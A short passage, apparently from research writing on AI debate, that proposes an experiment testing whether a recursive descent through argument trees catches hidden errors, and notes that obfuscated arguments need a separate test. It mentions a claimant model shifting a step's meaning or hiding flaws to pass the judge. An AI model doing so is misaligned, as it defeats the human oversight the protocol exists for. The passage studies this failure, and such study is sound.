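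Even a small experiment could compare a descent with whole-tree verification. Suppose researchers wrote 100 trees of 30 steps each and hid an error in half of them. Three people judging every step separately would make 9,000 judgements. Claimants would then defend the same trees against strong challengers, who should win exactly when a step fails its check. If a flawed tree survived, researchers could tell from the record whether the challenger had missed the error, the claimant had changed its meaning, or the judge had disagreed with the three people.

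Such a test would measure how the descent handles errors that a challenger can find. Obfuscated arguments need a separate test with deep trees and hidden flaws. Guan and Hou recommend running that second test only after models can write coherent subclaims and the verdicts on the last step are consistent.
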